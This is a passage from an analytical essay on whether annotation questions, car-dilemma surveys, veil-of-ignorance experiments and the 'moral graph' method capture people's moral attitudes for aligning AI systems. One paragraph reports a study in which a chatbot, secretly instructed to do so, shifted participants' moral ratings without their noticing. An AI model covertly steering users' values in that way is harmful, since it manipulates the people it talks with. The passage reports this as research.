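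If this is right, the second question engages something close to social hostility, because the worker has to consider whether to accuse someone. It doesn't engage her endorsement of the rule. She can enforce a ban on large dogs while thinking the ban is silly, just as an annotator can apply a privacy rule she doesn't care about. To learn the worker's own view, a researcher would have to ask whether keeping the dog is wrong, not whether it breaks the rule.

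The choice of question also affects models trained on the answers. When Balagopalan and colleagues trained models on the descriptive labels, the models flagged violations where people asked to judge whether the rule was broken did not. Accuracy fell about as much as it did from adding 20–40% random noise to the labels. A developer who treats harm labels as judgements about what a model may write could likewise end up with a model stricter than its annotators.

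### What people approve of and what they would buy

People can approve of a policy for everyone and still want something else for themselves. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, found this in online surveys about self-driving cars that must either kill pedestrians or sacrifice their passengers. In the first survey, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the third, participants imagined being in the car with a family member. On average they still rated the sacrifice as moral, but their median likelihood of buying a car that would make it was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that always protected its passengers.

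In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. They did this once for how moral each was, once for how comfortable they were with other people's cars working that way, and once for how likely they were to buy such a car. Programming that sacrificed the passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for other people's cars, but 33 for their own.

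The same people gave one answer as citizens and another as consumers, as Sagoff's students did about the ski resort. A label recording only which car they would buy would hide their moral view. But people can also have a selfish reason to want others to have self-sacrificing cars, because such cars make the roads safer for everyone outside them. Anyone who wants them only for that reason resembles Stevenson's munition maker, who praises war because it sells weapons. Participants still approved of the sacrifice when they imagined being in the car themselves, which is better evidence of a moral attitude.

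Even then, participants may have thought the sacrifice admirable without thinking it wrong to refuse. In the fifth survey, the median rating for the morality of the sacrifice was 70 out of 100, but average support for legally requiring it was below the midpoint in every scenario. Low support for a law doesn't show that participants thought refusing was acceptable, since people can think adultery wrong and still oppose a law against it. A researcher would learn more by asking participants whether they would feel guilty about buying a car that protects its passengers, or would blame a neighbour who did. Bonnefon and colleagues leave blame for later discussion.

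### Choosing without knowing one's position

People in the car surveys could state their principles without giving anything up. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, instead gave people a choice that affected their earnings. They borrowed the veil of ignorance from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people would choose fair principles for a society if they didn't know what position they would have in it. Harsanyi used a similar device to define ethical preferences.

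Across five studies, 2,508 people did a task in which groups of four harvested trees and each player earned a bonus for every tree. Some fields had far more trees than others. Each participant chose a principle for an AI assistant: help the most disadvantaged players, or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping the players who already had the best fields. Half chose before learning which field was theirs, and the other half already knew. The other three players were computer programs, though participants in most of the studies believed they were people.

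In the first four studies, the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged were between 2.2 and 9.3 times as high behind the veil. In the fifth, where the researchers called the options only "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed their effects in charts, the veil made no significant difference. People apparently needed the options described in words to see the choice as one about fairness.

A cautious person might choose to help the disadvantaged only as insurance against getting a bad field. Weidinger and colleagues found that attitudes to risk explained only 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil in the first study, whereas mentions of fairness in people's explanations accounted for 51.2%. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because people explained their choices afterwards, and those who had chosen to help the disadvantaged were naturally more likely to write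 that this was fair.

The test of endorsement is more convincing. After the harvest, the researchers assigned each participant a new field at random and asked which principle they would choose for another round. In the second study, among people who could now earn more by switching, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the disadvantaged kept to this principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. A wish to insure against getting a bad field can't explain this, because they now knew that they would get one of the better ones. A general liking for consistency can't explain it either, since only 29% of those who had chosen the largest harvest behind the veil kept to that principle when it would cost them money. The extra round was hypothetical, however, so participants gave up no real money by keeping a principle.

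The experiment also shows that a choice between two options can be evidence of a moral attitude if the researcher controls what the chooser knows. Annotators could choose a rule for how models handle confidences before learning whether they will be the user, the sister or a parent in the next example. But the method suits some moral views better than others. The woman who thinks that people owe special loyalty to their own sisters may have no way to show it when she doesn't know which person she will be.

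### The moral graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) keep the pairwise comparison but ask participants which of two values is wiser, rather than which of two responses is better. They tried their six-step method with 500 people representative of Americans in age, sex and political affiliation.

1. The participant picks one of three difficult requests to ChatGPT, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and says what ChatGPT should consider when it replies.
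2. A chatbot based on GPT-4 asks what the participant pays attention to when making similar choices. If she answers with a slogan or a rule, it asks what good thing the rule protects, or asks for a story from her own life.
3. The chatbot sets aside anything that is only a means to an end. When someone picks a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, it matters that the place is open, but only as a means. Whether it allows an intimate conversation matters to her for its own sake. The remaining considerations go on a "values card", which she can edit.
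4. GPT-4 writes stories in which an imaginary person moves from one value to another. Each participant reads three and says whether the person became wiser.
5. If most participants agree that the person did, the researchers draw an arrow from the first value to the second, for that kind of situation. The values and arrows make up the moral graph.
6. PageRank, an algorithm developed for ranking web pages, gives each value a score based on the arrows that lead to it and the scores of the values they come from.

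Klingefjord and colleagues call a new value "wiser" than an old one if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the old one. The new value may clarify what was important about the old one, or balance it against something else. Suppose participants agree that respecting a confidence is wiser than keeping the family informed, and that helping people share their own news is wiser still. Respecting a confidence and helping people share their own news each have one arrow leading to them, so counting arrows would produce a tie. PageRank also takes account of where the arrows come from. With its usual settings, it gives 18% of the total score to keeping the family informed, 34% to respecting a confidence and 47% to helping people share their own news.

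The trial produced 85 values and 100 arrows, and 97% of participants completed a values card. The median participant took 15 minutes. When the researchers showed people where their value had ended up, 89% thought its position was fair. Among women who had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy", and it rose towards the top of the ranking as more people took part. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as a sign that the method can find expertise without anyone choosing the experts, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one value on one topic.

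Of these methods, the moral graph comes closest to asking about endorsement. Participants judge whether one way of choosing improves on another, which is closer to what Watson meant by a person's values than to Frankfurt's second-order desires, which concern the desires a person wants to have. The method shares a limitation with Watson's account, since values in this sense need not be moral. For example, the man who discovers what he had been missing in Bruckner has arguably become wiser about music.

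The method can also lose moral judgements. A participant who begins with "Abortion is murder" disapproves of abortion and probably thinks everyone else should too. The chatbot treats her statement as a slogan and looks for a value behind it. She may finish with a card about helping the girl find people with more experience of life. Participants generally felt that the cards expressed what they cared about, and those who had begun with ideological statements were no less satisfied than the rest. But someone can care about good mentors and still think abortion is murder. The card may be a good guide to how a model should talk to the girl, but it leaves out the participant's judgement about abortion. So the wide agreement in the trial comes partly from setting aside the statements people disagree about.

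GPT-4 may have influenced the agreement too, because the researchers had it write stories that made each change look like a gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that this leaves the method open to the model's biases. They could test for this by giving half of the participants a story in which the person changes in the opposite direction. If most people in both groups approved of the change they read about, the arrows would reflect persuasive writing more than shared values.

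A chatbot can also change the attitudes it is supposed to record. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 young adults rated the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed some of these acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to lower high ratings and raise low ones. Among those who returned two weeks later, high ratings fell on average from 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale after the conversation, and to 6.8 by the follow-up. Low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out the tendency of extreme ratings to drift towards the middle as the explanation.

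Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one, so people may not notice when a conversation changes their views. The interviewer in the moral graph had instructions to ask questions rather than persuade, so it presumably has a weaker effect. Still, a participant who is happy with her card may have adopted the value on it during the interview. Ratings of how much punishment the wrongdoers deserved changed less consistently than ratings of immorality, which suggests a person's verdict can shift without a matching change in hostility.

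*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper co-written by all three inventors of the moral graph, develops the idea into a general programme. It argues that preferences mix values with impulses, addictions and social pressure, and that free text has a similar problem because people can write down anything and call it a value. It proposes "thick models of value", which it describes as still mostly theoretical. These restrict what may count as a value, for example by excluding things people want only as a means to something else. The restrictions would help to separate values from tastes, but whoever writes them also decides whether "abortion is murder" counts as a value or a slogan. Klingefjord's *Wise AI* describes a small grant for a more practical next step, fine-tuning an open model on synthetic data.

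### Marks that the questions reach and miss

| Question | Closest mark | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| How morally wrong would this be, and how bad for you? (Van Bavel and colleagues) | Same judgement for everyone | Endorsement, guilt and blame |
| Does this break the rule? (Balagopalan and colleagues) | Readiness to accuse someone | Whether the person accepts the rule |
| Which car is more moral, and which would you buy? (Bonnefon and colleagues) | A judgement that survives changing places | Whether it would be wrong to choose otherwise |
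| Which principle do you choose before knowing your position? (Weidinger and colleagues) | Impartiality, and endorsement once the position is known | Special loyalties, and hostility to people who choose differently |
| Which value is wiser? (Klingefjord and colleagues) | Endorsement | Disapproval of acts, and the difference between moral and other values |

Guilt and resentment are central to Gibbard's account but are missing from all five. They would be easy to add. An annotator who has marked response A as worse could say whether she would feel guilty for sending it, and whether the sister would be right to resent the user.

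### Written reasons and written principles

Annotators can also reveal moral attitudes in their own words. Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference dataset includes annotators' written reasons for their preferences. Researchers could sort these reasons as Weidinger and colleagues sorted their participants' explanations. In that study, two people who didn't know which group a participant belonged to marked whether each explanation mentioned fairness or equality, and they agreed closely. Mentioning fairness when nobody has suggested it is more telling than ticking it on a list.

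General statements are harder to interpret. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that 49% of PRISM's participants asked for truthfulness when they described how AI should behave, while most other values came up in fewer than a quarter of the descriptions. But some of these participants meant that a model should cite sources, some wanted expert opinion, and others wanted it to voice unpopular views. They may all dislike being misled, but they would object to different responses.

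Developers also write principles, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, that describe how they want their models to behave. Edelman and colleagues object that such documents don't settle how their principles apply. A model instructed to be helpful might give a student the answers to a take-home exam, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the concepts without giving the answers.

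Even so, a principle against deception has much clearer moral content than a thousand labels that happen to favour honest responses. It identifies the relevant feature, applies to every user, and can come with reasons. But whose attitude it expresses is less clear. The employee who drafted it may think deception is wrong, while a colleague may have approved it because deceptive models lose customers, and a lawyer because they attract lawsuits. On an expressivist view, someone who sincerely asserts the principle as a moral claim expresses an attitude, but a reader can't infer from the document that its authors all share that attitude.

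The public has even less claim to be the author. Liu and colleagues observe that leading companies largely settle such questions in internal philosophical discussions. Public consultation helps only if people vote on something definite. People who disagree about abortion, secrets and lying can all vote for "The AI should always do the right thing", one of the statements Klingefjord and colleagues list from an earlier consultation for Anthropic.

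A principle's wording is also a poor guide to its effect on a model. Liu and colleagues trained models on one value at a time and measured how this changed their adherence to the others. The similarity between two values' written descriptions had a correlation of only 0.05 with how training on one changed adherence to the other. Measures based on a model's internal activity when it applied the values did better, at 0.45. Even if everyone at a company sincerely endorsed a principle, the trained model might not behave as they intended.

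### Answers that look good

People may answer a moral question in a way that makes them look good, a tendency psychologists call social desirability bias. An annotator who doesn't care about other people's secrets still knows what a decent person is supposed to say about them. People may also want to please their own side. Edelman and colleagues note that people asked for their values often answer with political slogans, which may signal loyalty to a group or summarize a view they have thought through.

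The car surveys suggest that the bias has limits. Many participants admitted that they wouldn't buy the car they had called more moral, which people who mainly wanted to impress would be unlikely to do. Weidinger and colleagues reduced the temptation further by telling participants that no other player would find out who had chosen the principle, and by attaching money to the choice. Neither precaution stops people from wanting to look good to the researchers or to themselves. A researcher could estimate the remaining bias by asking some annotators anonymously and others by name. Ordinary preference labels have a similar problem, since paid annotators want to look like good workers when their employer checks how often they agree with its own staff.

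Willingness to speak up can introduce error, but it is also some evidence that an annotator accepts a norm. On Gibbard's account, someone who accepts a norm is prepared to avow it in discussion. But she must also tend to act and feel as the norm requires, and an annotator who only wants to seem decent lacks that tendency.

### Approval without action

Critics can object that moral approval means little if it doesn't guide what people do. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) treats the car surveys as a reason not to draw early conclusions from surveys, which may not reflect the real situation. But the car surveys are weaker evidence of hypocrisy than they seem, because nobody in them bought a car, so they only show a gap between two things people say.

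A real gap wouldn't prove insincerity either. Hare held that a sincere moral judgement overrides other desires, but a father who buys the car that protects his children may sincerely think he ought to have bought the other one. Björnsson and McPherson require only that a person who judges an act wrong be averse to it, other things being equal, and they allow exceptions. The father's reaction afterwards is more informative than his purchase. If he feels guilty, or avoids the subject with his neighbours, he probably meant what he told the researchers. If he is perfectly comfortable and would think no worse of anyone who did the same, he probably regards buying the other car as a noble gesture at most.

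### Attitudes that people do not report

Some people have moral attitudes that they would deny if asked. Huckleberry Finn would have said it was wrong to help Jim, even though he helped him. An annotator might say she has no views about privacy, yet reject every response that exposes somebody's secret, even if it is well written and useful. A researcher would miss her attitude by asking her directly, but would see at least a hint of it in her choices.

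Her choices can't show that her attitude to gossip is moral, since she might merely find it distasteful. A researcher could show her the pattern and ask whether she stands by it, whether she would mind if others chose differently, and whether she would be ashamed to have written the responses she rejected. Wu's participants readily defended choices they had never made, so the researcher should also show her a false pattern, such as a habit of rejecting responses that mention money. If she defends both patterns with equal conviction, her answers are poor evidence that she endorses either.
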